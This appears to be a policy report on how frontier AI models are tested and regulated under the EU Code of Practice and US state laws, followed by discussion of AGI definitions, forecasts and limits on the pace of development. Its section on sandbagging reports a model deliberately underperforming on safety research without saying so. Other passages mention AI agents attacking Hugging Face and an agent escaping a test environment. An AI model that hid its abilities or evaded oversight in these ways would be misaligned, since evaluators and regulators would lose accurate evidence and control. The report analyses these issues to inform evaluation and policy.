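The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most detailed testing rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a developer has obeyed the AI Act. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

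A developer that signs the Code first writes a framework for managing systemic risk. For each main risk it defines measurable "tiers" of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. It must also forecast when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. Before releasing a model, the developer carries out a full assessment:

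1. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others, and write scenarios showing how each could lead to harm.
2. It analyses each risk by gathering outside evidence (such as records of past incidents), testing the model, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
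3. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for errors in the assessment.
4. If any risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards or restricts the release, then repeats the assessment.

The developer sends a report of the results to the Commission's AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for releasing the model would no longer hold.

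The Code sets demanding procedural requirements but leaves the main judgement to the developer, which sets its own risk tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification but has no numerical limit to compare it with.

### What American states require

SB 53 leaves even more to the developer because it doesn't require any particular test. A large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes, as a California State Assembly analysis notes, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties if it doesn't. According to the statute's findings, which AGORA reproduces, some developers' voluntary reporting had been inconsistent or insufficient.

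Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". Companies have much of the technical expertise, so they design the safety practices and disclose their evidence for the government to check. The approach suits a field in which officials don't yet know which rules would work, but California has so far done more to establish company-designed practices and disclosure than government checks.

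From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this duty as a significant step beyond the other states' laws. An engrossed draft of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law, gives auditors access to unredacted documents and bars developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result.

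The audit covers "compliance" with the part of the law on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer did what the law and the developer's own framework require, but doesn't have to test the model. A developer could pass by carefully following a lax framework.

Two California laws of September 2026 deal with the people who would check AI systems. SB 813 directs a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from 2029, bans unregistered people from selling audits of compliance with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It also forbids auditors to negotiate for a job with a company while auditing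 it.

The laws gave the agency until January 2028 for the criteria and January 2029 for the registry. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* moved these deadlines up to May and December 2027. The laws do not require companies to use outside testers. The Governor's November recommendations would require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, against baseline standards set by the state.

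| Rule | Who checks | What they check | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer and, in most cases, outside evaluators | The model's abilities and safeguards | Before release and regularly afterwards |
| SB 53 | The developer | Whatever its own framework specifies | In force |
| Illinois law | An outside auditor | Whether the developer complied with the rules on frameworks | Every year from 2028 |
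| SB 813 | A state-designated verifier, if a company hires one | The risks of a model or system | Criteria due by May 2027 |
| AB 1405 | A registered auditor, if a company hires one | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Registry due by December 2027 |
| California's November recommendation | Independent testers | The model's safety at every stage | Not yet law |

### One evaluation from start to finish

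Hacking is a good example because much of the testing is public. The harm is a large-scale cyberattack, one of the four risks the Code requires providers to assess.

Testers begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, what they already have and what they would need from the AI model. For example, a small criminal group might have found a way into a company's network but lack the skill to take it over, so the AI model would have to explore the network, find weaknesses and move from one machine to the next. If the criminals were already experts, testers would want to know how much time the model saved them rather than whether it could replace them.

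Testers can't break into a real company, so the next step is to build tasks that resemble the attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds. In narrow "capture-the-flag" tasks, an agent has to exploit a planted flaw to find a hidden piece of text. These tasks are fairly inexpensive to repeat and show which individual skills a model has. The institute also builds simulated networks to test whether a model can combine those skills. It estimates that one of these networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours.

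Next, the testers elicit the model's capabilities by giving it suitable tools and instructions, and enough inference compute to finish. They often use a version with few safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. No model the institute tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens.

The testers then compare the result with a capability threshold. For example, a developer might require its strongest safeguards once a model can take over a simulated network in one of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on one of the institute's networks, so it would exceed that threshold.

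Finally, the developer decides how to release the model. Anthropic chose a restricted release for Mythos Preview, while OpenAI planned to offer Astra widely but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. Developers commonly publish their test results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model.

Even a clear success has limits as evidence. Three successes in ten attempts on a vulnerable test network show that the model can plan and carry out a long attack, but not how often it would succeed against a company with a good security team.

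### Hazards that are not on the list

The developer of a general model has to choose which harms to test for, whereas the harm is obvious for a model that only designs toxins. The four risks that the Code requires developers to assess are a sensible start. The Code also lists 14 capabilities that might contribute to a systemic risk, from hacking and persuasion to controlling physical machinery. These capabilities could be more dangerous in combination, and there are 91 pairs and 364 sets of three, even before testers consider different tools, users or instructions.

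No developer could test everything a general model might do, so the Code also requires some open-ended testing, in which people look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed set of questions. This can reveal hazards that a fixed set would miss, but nobody can say how much of the model's behaviour it has covered.

Developers can also skip outside evaluation for a given risk if a model counts as "similarly safe or safer", which means it scores no higher than an earlier safe model on any relevant benchmark and has no known differences that would make it more dangerous. This spares developers from repeating a long assessment after every small update. But benchmark scores can hide changes in particular abilities. The AI Security Institute found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests, even though they were better on average.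 A model with lower scores could likewise be better at a dangerous task that the benchmarks leave out.

Generality also makes the final decision more consequential. Under the Code, a developer can't go ahead until it finds every identified risk acceptable, so one bad result for hacking could delay a product that millions of people want for harmless work. The prospect of delay gives the developer a strong commercial reason to choose an easier test or interpret an ambiguous result favourably.

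### How much effort the testers make

The institute's 2026 experiments with higher token limits show how much a score can depend on inference compute. On its narrow hacking tasks, success rates rose steadily with the limit. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. The latest models improved further with more than 100 million.

Raising the token limit also improved performance outside hacking. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two sets of software engineering tasks by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, performance rose by about 22% with a limit of up to 5 million.

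In hacking and software engineering, an agent typically uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on a task that takes an hour, and billions on a week's work. An evaluation with a fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for a serious attack. Testers may then record a lack of ability when the model only ran out of tokens.

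The institute measured hacking tasks by how long they take a person, then estimated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. Among models from the past year, progress was also about 60% faster when the institute measured it with the higher limit.

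Extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether an attack succeeds, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual compute limit. A limit that is more than enough for medical questions could be far too low for hacking, so testers can't use one limit for everything a general model does.

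The Code requires developers to match the effort that a likely attacker would make, which could be large. In its rules on protecting models from theft, the Code describes an attacker with about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to €1 million. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt using 50 million tokens costs $500, so $1 million would pay for 2,000 attempts.

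Developers test their models in different ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' testing with the Code's requirement. It reports that some hacking tests had flexible token limits, and that some weapons tests gave a model five attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

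Thorough elicitation can itself be dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could test their full hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A less thorough test would have been safer but revealed less about the models.

### What 100 failures show

Suppose testers give a model plenty of compute and it still fails at a dangerous task in all 100 attempts. If its true success rate were 3%, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%, but they can't conclude that it is zero. For larger numbers of attempts, they can approximate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of failures.

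| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A 3% success rate might be tolerable for a tool with a few dozen vetted users, but a general model may receive millions of requests a day. If it receives 10 million, and one in 100,000 is a serious attempt at the dangerous task, then three of those 100 daily attempts would succeed at a 3% rate, or about 1,100 a year. The test would not have ruled out that many successes, though the true number could be zero.

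A determined attacker can exploit even lower success rates. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of failing all 100 tests. An attacker who makes 2,000 attempts has about an 86% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent and the attacker can tell when one has worked.

Running more tests helps, but the cost rises quickly. To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate on a task is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. At $500 an attempt, that would cost about $15 million for a single task. This is why testers run long, realistic attacks only a few times. They might run such a test only three times, and a model with a true success rate of 30% would have a 34% chance of failing all three.

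Testing a model on more dangerous tasks weakens the bound that testers can place on all of its success rates at once. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a single task, they can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3%. If it fails all 100 attempts at each of 50 tasks, they can be 95% confident only that every one of the 50 rates is below about 6.7%. These bounds apply only to the tasks and instructions the testers used, so the model could succeed more often at another task, or at one of the 50 if a user finds a better way to instruct it.

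The standard of proof a developer uses for each of a general model's abilities must also depend on how severe the harm could be. A 3% chance of writing a convincing fraudulent email is hardly worth measuring, because people can write such emails themselves. The same chance of completing a plan for a biological weapon would be alarming even if only a few people ever tried.

### Models that do not do their best

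These calculations assume that the model tries equally hard in tests and in ordinary use. The Code warns of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly because it has detected a test. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Britain's AI Security Institute concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

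OpenAI's finding means that testers have to consider whether a model that fails a test is holding back, although the finding concerns safety research and doesn't show that the model hid dangerous abilities in capability evaluations. Repeating the test helps little, because a model that holds back once may do so every time. Fine-tuning, which the Code lists as an elicitation method, is a better check. If a little training on similar tasks produces a sudden large improvement, the model probably had much of the ability already. But this check takes a lot of work, and a general model has many abilities to check.

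### Safety margins and retesting

Supporters of evaluations can accept these limits and still want the tests, because a developer doesn't need certainty if it leaves enough room for error. The Code's safety margin is meant to provide that room, and it must allow for poor elicitation, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that fail.

The Code gives no figure for the margin, and the institute's results suggest that it may have to be large. A developer might want strong safeguards on any model that can reliably complete an eight-hour attack. If it tests a model with 2.5 million tokens and the model manages only two hours, a quarter of the threshold, the margin seems generous. But the same model might manage 14 hours with 50 million tokens, so that margin could be far too small. Testing at several token limits is safer, because the developer can see whether performance is still rising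 when the tokens run out. The institute now does this, and is trying to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones.

Developers can retest a model to account for changes after release. Under the Code, they must update their assessment if a model gains tools, receives more inference compute or undergoes further training that materially changes its abilities. For their most capable models, they must generally send the AI Office an update at least every six months. If they change a model deliberately, they must complete a new assessment before the change reaches customers. They can then add filters or withdraw access, unless they have already published the weights.

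### Outside testers

Independent evaluators can catch mistakes that a developer has missed or would rather ignore. The Code requires developers to use them before release, unless the model is similarly safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. After release, developers must give independent researchers free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can't normally delay publication of the researchers' findings for more than 30 business days.

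The British government has less access to models, despite the institute's expertise. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists among the gaps in British regulation the lack of legal powers to examine models, independent verification, and evidence of safety before release. OpenAI supports independent assessments and a larger role for public institutions in testing models before release.

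Outside testers still face the statistical problem, and those paid by developers have a conflict of interest. SB 813 lets verifiers charge market rates as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. This stops developers from paying only for favorable results, but a company that dislikes one verifier's findings can hire another next time. California's November proposal for state standards would limit this by requiring every verifier to apply the same minimum.

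### Learning from incidents

Incident reports can reveal hazards that the tests missed, including ones nobody thought to look for. A developer that signs the Code must send a first report within two days if its model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These duties apply throughout a model's life, including before release, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have been reportable under the Code. It was unclear whether SB 53 covered the attack.

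The engrossed Illinois bill sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Both use the same four definitions of a critical safety incident, so the shorter deadline doesn't help with events outside those definitions.

Reports also arrive only after something has gone wrong, so they are a poor way to discover that a model can help cause a pandemic. They are more useful if smaller failures come before a serious one. The Code asks developers to reconsider their assessments after a "near miss", which could have become a serious incident but didn't. A developer may learn more from an agent that escapes a test environment and does no damage than from 100 failed attempts at a task on its list of evaluations.

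## What general-purpose models imply about AGI timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Many people who want stricter laws expect it within a few years, and they often cite the breadth of today's models as evidence. This argument assumes that breadth is a sign that AGI is near and that governments should regulate now if AGI is near, but either assumption could be wrong.

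### Gato and its 604 tasks

In May 2022, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022), an early experiment in how many tasks one model could do. The paper describes Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks. Gato used the same weights to play Atari games, caption photographs, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

Gato worked much like a small language model. The researchers converted all its data, not just text, into a sequence of tokens. They cut pictures into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and divided the range of each continuous quantity, such as the force on a robot's joint, into 1,024 numbered steps. Button presses were already whole numbers. The network then learned to predict the next piece of text or the next action. To play a game, it received the current screen, predicted a button press, received the next screen and so on. A recorded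 demonstration at the start usually showed it which task to do.

Most of Gato's training data came from specialised agents that had each learned one task, and Gato learned to imitate them. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the specialist scores 100%, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks. It matched or beat the average human at 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari did so at 44 games, so at that size, training on many kinds of task made the network worse at Atari.

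Gato had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on roughly 520 billion tokens. Its training took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual formula, less than a twentieth of the European Commission's figure for general-purpose models. A model like Gato can therefore do hundreds of different tasks and still be far below a legal threshold meant to identify generality.

Reed and colleagues also tested whether broad training helped Gato with unfamiliar tasks. They left four tasks out of the training data: swinging up a pole on a cart, a simulated assembly task, collecting apples in a 3D world and Atari boxing. Ideally, Gato would have learned each one from a demonstration in its prompt, but it could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for a useful demonstration. The researchers instead fine-tuned a smaller version of the model on each task.

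The results were mixed. Pretraining on all the other data helped most with the pole and assembly tasks. With the apples, pretraining on similar 3D worlds alone worked just as well. At boxing, a network with no pretraining did better than any of the pretrained ones.

Transfer between closely related tasks was more impressive. In Gato's training data, the robot arm had only stacked red blocks on blue ones. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, with some simulated examples added, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained on the new task from scratch.

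Reactions to Gato varied. Nando de Freitas, one of its senior researchers, wrote that "it's all about scale now", according to The Next Web. In 2022, *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop*, a review of research on robots and simulated bodies, called Gato the first big attempt at a unified model for such agents. Some forecasters called it a subhuman AGI and began asking how much larger it would have to be to reach human level. Sceptics compared it to a folder of separate models, because users still had to fine-tune it for each new task.

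### Learning new tasks

The sceptics were largely right about Gato. Nearly every one of its 604 tasks needed its own recordings, usually from an already trained specialist model, so adding another task would have taken about as much work. The number of tasks mostly reflected how much data DeepMind had collected. It would have been better evidence of progress towards AGI if each new task had taken less effort to learn.

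The AI researcher François Chollet made a similar argument in 2019. As Krakauer summarises it, benchmarks measure skill, and a developer can increase a model's skill with enough training data even if the model gains no general ability to reason.

Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, an organisation that tests how efficiently AI systems learn. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then plan how to win. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and uses the median number of actions they needed as a standard of efficiency.

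In the spring of 2026, general-purpose models could hardly do ARC-AGI-3 at all. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder reported that the record was 7.8% before Claude Opus 5 came out in July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 99.9% and, at its highest reasoning setting, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

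This is much stronger evidence of general ability than Gato's 604 tasks, because Astra had to work out each game's rules. But developers knew the format and could have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world.

Success on one kind of unfamiliar puzzle is also a poor predictor of success on another. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scores 96.5% on the original puzzles and 81.7% on a harder set, but under 3% on the games.

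### Definitions that can be measured

Whether general-purpose models count as AGI depends on the definition. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the best language models already were AGI, because they could discuss almost any topic and do a wide range of tasks in several languages. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) objected that breadth is not enough if a model is often wrong, and proposed rating models on both generality and performance.

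Morris and colleagues rate AI systems on five levels of performance. An "emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person, and a "competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult. "Expert" and "exceptional" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Each system is also classed as narrow or general. AlphaFold was superhuman but narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was an emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues think competent AGI, which requires median skill at most non-physical tasks, best fits many earlier definitions. One is from co-author Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can.

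Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite, since no developer can prepare a system for every possible use. But they also argue, in reply to people who think that only learning counts, that if testers keep adding tasks and a system keeps passing nearly all of them, its remaining failures will eventually be too unusual to matter in practice.

They did not propose a benchmark, and left open which tasks to include and how many a system must pass. Two people using the same definition could therefore disagree about whether GPT-6 is a competent AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose several levels of generality instead of two. Their levels depend on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares the schemes.

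Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI more precisely, as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score an AI on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Each is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
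| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In the AGI test proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, which scores ten abilities, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing memories, because it could not keep learning from experience. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the familiar objection that adding up the scores can hide a missing ability. Under a harmonic mean, a single zero makes the overall score zero, so both GPT-4 and GPT-5 would get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a system with 90 points out of 100 and no long-term memory would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing all ten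 scores.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this kind of definition measures how many areas a system covers without requiring it to cope with new conditions. That is a fair criticism of the overall design, though two of the ten abilities involve solving new problems and retaining new information.

The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that memory still matters. Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that preserved its internal reasoning from one request to the next. When it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%. Engineers can evidently work around some weaknesses in memory, but Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is. A workaround that succeeds may be good enough for someone forecasting the effects of AI, though Hendrycks and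 colleagues doubt that it will be for tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience.

Neither framework has settled the matter. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels framework, argues that existing tests still don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

### What the trends measure

Most AGI forecasts extrapolate from measures that are easier to track. The research organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks are mostly in software. According to akimakimov in the blog *AGI Progress Journal*, the horizon was 394 minutes for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 870 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 eight weeks later.

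Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. If horizons keep doubling every seven months from Opus 4.6's 14.5 hours, they will reach about 140 hours by the end of 2027, or three and a half weeks of full-time work. akimakimov had estimated a doubling time of 89 days from more recent data. At that rate, the horizon would reach about 3,200 hours by then, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. The jump between the two models implies an even shorter doubling time of 49 days, but the jump was within the normal scatter of results, so it is a poor basis for a forecast.

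Epoch AI's capability index is broader. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on it in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, a gain of about 1.2 points a month. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the gain was about 1.5 points a month. These figures suggest that the speedup Epoch AI found in 2024 has lasted, but that progress has not kept accelerating. No score on the index corresponds to AGI.

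The most dramatic change has been in mathematics. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* OpenAI reports 98%. The test can no longer distinguish between the strongest models, so further progress will have to be measured in other ways.

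Programming and mathematics are unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can often check whether an answer is right. Rapid progress in such fields is therefore good evidence about those fields, but weaker evidence about the other tasks an AGI would have to do.

### When models have to be right every time

A system that can do a difficult job once may still be too unreliable to do it unsupervised. If a model has a 97% chance of success at each step of a task and any error ruins the task, it has only about an even chance of completing 23 steps.

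*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures this kind of reliability on questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 families of four similar questions, and a model gets full credit for a family only if it answers all four correctly on each of four tries.

The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to get all 16 answers in a family right, their average fell to 86%. If errors occurred at random, it would have fallen to about 60%, so the leading models are fairly consistent but repeatedly miss certain questions. Across all 18 models in the study, 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects.

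The exam probably understates how reliable models are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Individual human testers were right 91% of the time on the original question in each family, even though the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three of four testers could answer. Nobody asked the testers to repeat questions, so the study can't show that people are more consistent than the best models.

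People were least accurate on mathematical and logical questions, while models were least accurate on visual ones. Under the levels framework, a system that was good at most tasks could still be a competent AGI despite a few odd failures. Such failures matter more under a definition that Morris and colleagues quote from the psychologist Gary Marcus, which requires reliability comparable to a human's.

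The weakness may not last. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, got full marks on 83% of the families, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, got full marks on 92% in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable improved from 50% to 74% between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

### Forecasts of different events

Four prominent forecasts from late 2026 seem to disagree by more than a decade, but they concern different events.

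Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally estimated it at 65%, according to Digg's report of 25 November, *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Aigazine notes that Legg has made similar predictions since 2009, so the forecast is not simply a reaction to the latest models.

Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, expects AGI within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in October in *"It's Soon"*. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is whether a system trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, as Albert Einstein did by 1915. Almost no human could pass that test, so his standard appears to be much higher than Legg's.

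Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. A major reason for the shorter timeline was the speed of progress in mathematics.

The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would become better than any human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

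| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years of October 2026 |
| Patel | AI equal to the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
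| Erdil | Full automation | Median estimate of 2040 |

Legg and Erdil could both be right. A system might match a typical person at most mental tasks in 2027, and full automation might still take another 13 years because of unreliable vision, slow adoption or the difficulty of building robots. Patel and Erdil disagree more directly, since Patel expects something by 2030 that is close to what Erdil thinks is unlikely before 2029.

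Legg and Hassabis know about research that outsiders haven't seen, which is a reason to take them seriously. They also work for a company that benefits when investors and customers believe AGI is close. Patel's reasoning is easier to assess because it depends on public results. It is weakest where it generalizes from mathematics to every other field. This is less of a problem for Patel's forecast about AI researchers than for the one about all experts, because AI research involves a lot of programming and mathematics.

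### From a forecast to a law

If Legg's forecast of a 65% chance of minimal AGI by 1 January 2028 is right, minimal AGI will more likely than not arrive before Illinois starts requiring outside audits of large developers on that date. If the chance is the same in each remaining month, about 8%, there is a 38% chance that it will arrive before June 2027, by which time California is due to have criteria for organisations that verify AI systems.

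Erdil's forecast, by contrast, implies an 80% chance that the Illinois audits will begin at least a year before AI surpasses every expert. A legislator therefore has to decide which event matters before asking whether a law will come in time.

Legg's forecast suggests that minimal AGI could arrive while the rules in force during 2027, mainly on transparency and incident reporting, still apply. That timing doesn't show that Illinois should start its audits sooner. Its auditors aren't required to test the models, so starting a year earlier might achieve little.

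Legislation is slow compared with these forecasts. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models five years later. Even in Illinois, the audit duty takes effect almost 18 months after the governor's signature. If Hassabis is right, a government that waits until AGI is undeniable will still be drafting its rules when companies are already using AGI. This is the best argument for acting on an uncertain forecast. A government can hedge by passing a law whose stricter duties apply only once models reach a specified level of ability.

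One argument for waiting is that early rules can age badly. The threshold of 10^26 operations dates from 2023, and by 2026 it did not cover most of Anthropic's new models. Forecasters can also misidentify the technology that will matter. In 2022 some people saw a larger Gato as the path to AGI, but the most capable systems of 2026 developed from language models, with reinforcement learning playing a much larger part. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive gradually, which would give governments time to see what goes wrong and write better rules.

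Waiting to regulate works only if clear evidence arrives well before serious harm. On ARC-AGI-3, the best models went from under 1% to nearly 100% in about five months. The December announcement about cryptography came only ten months after experts had judged such work beyond AI. Companies can also keep evidence to themselves unless the law requires them to share it. People who want to wait therefore have good reason to support transparency rules and incident reporting now, even if they oppose licences or limits on release.

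A more basic problem with arguing from AGI timelines is that a catastrophe does not require AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI" as AI that can engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" as AI that can carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. They say either could arrive before or after AGI. Morris and colleagues expect misuse to be the main risk from narrow systems and the lower levels of AGI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need human-level vision or long-term memory. A law that took effect only when experts agreed that AGI had arrived would not address such attacks before then.

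AGI could also arrive without creating much danger by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult, and most well-educated adults could not design a virus or take over a power grid. The danger would come from expertise well beyond that standard, or from running millions of copies at once. A regulator would learn more from testing for specific dangerous abilities, such as designing a virus, than from a total score out of 100.

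Timelines matter most for the automation of AI research. If AI systems could do all the work of developing their successors, capabilities might advance faster than regulators could evaluate them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Recursive AI" and distinguish it from AGI, since a system might be excellent at research and still make mistakes counting objects. Patel's forecast for AI researchers is therefore more relevant to this danger than Legg's forecast for minimal AGI. Forecasts like Patel's are also behind proposals to limit the pace of AI development.

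## Limits on the pace of AI development

The frontier AI laws in force set what developers must test, publish or report, but don't limit how fast their models may improve. Pacing would add such a limit. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The concern is that better models speed up AI research, which produces still better models. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, this cycle would continue with little or no human direction.

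A limit on the pace of AI development must apply to something measurable. The main candidates are how much AI has sped up research, how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and what share of a company's computing power goes to research.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on the speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

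METR's main measure was how quickly scores rose on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, they rose 1.9 times as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

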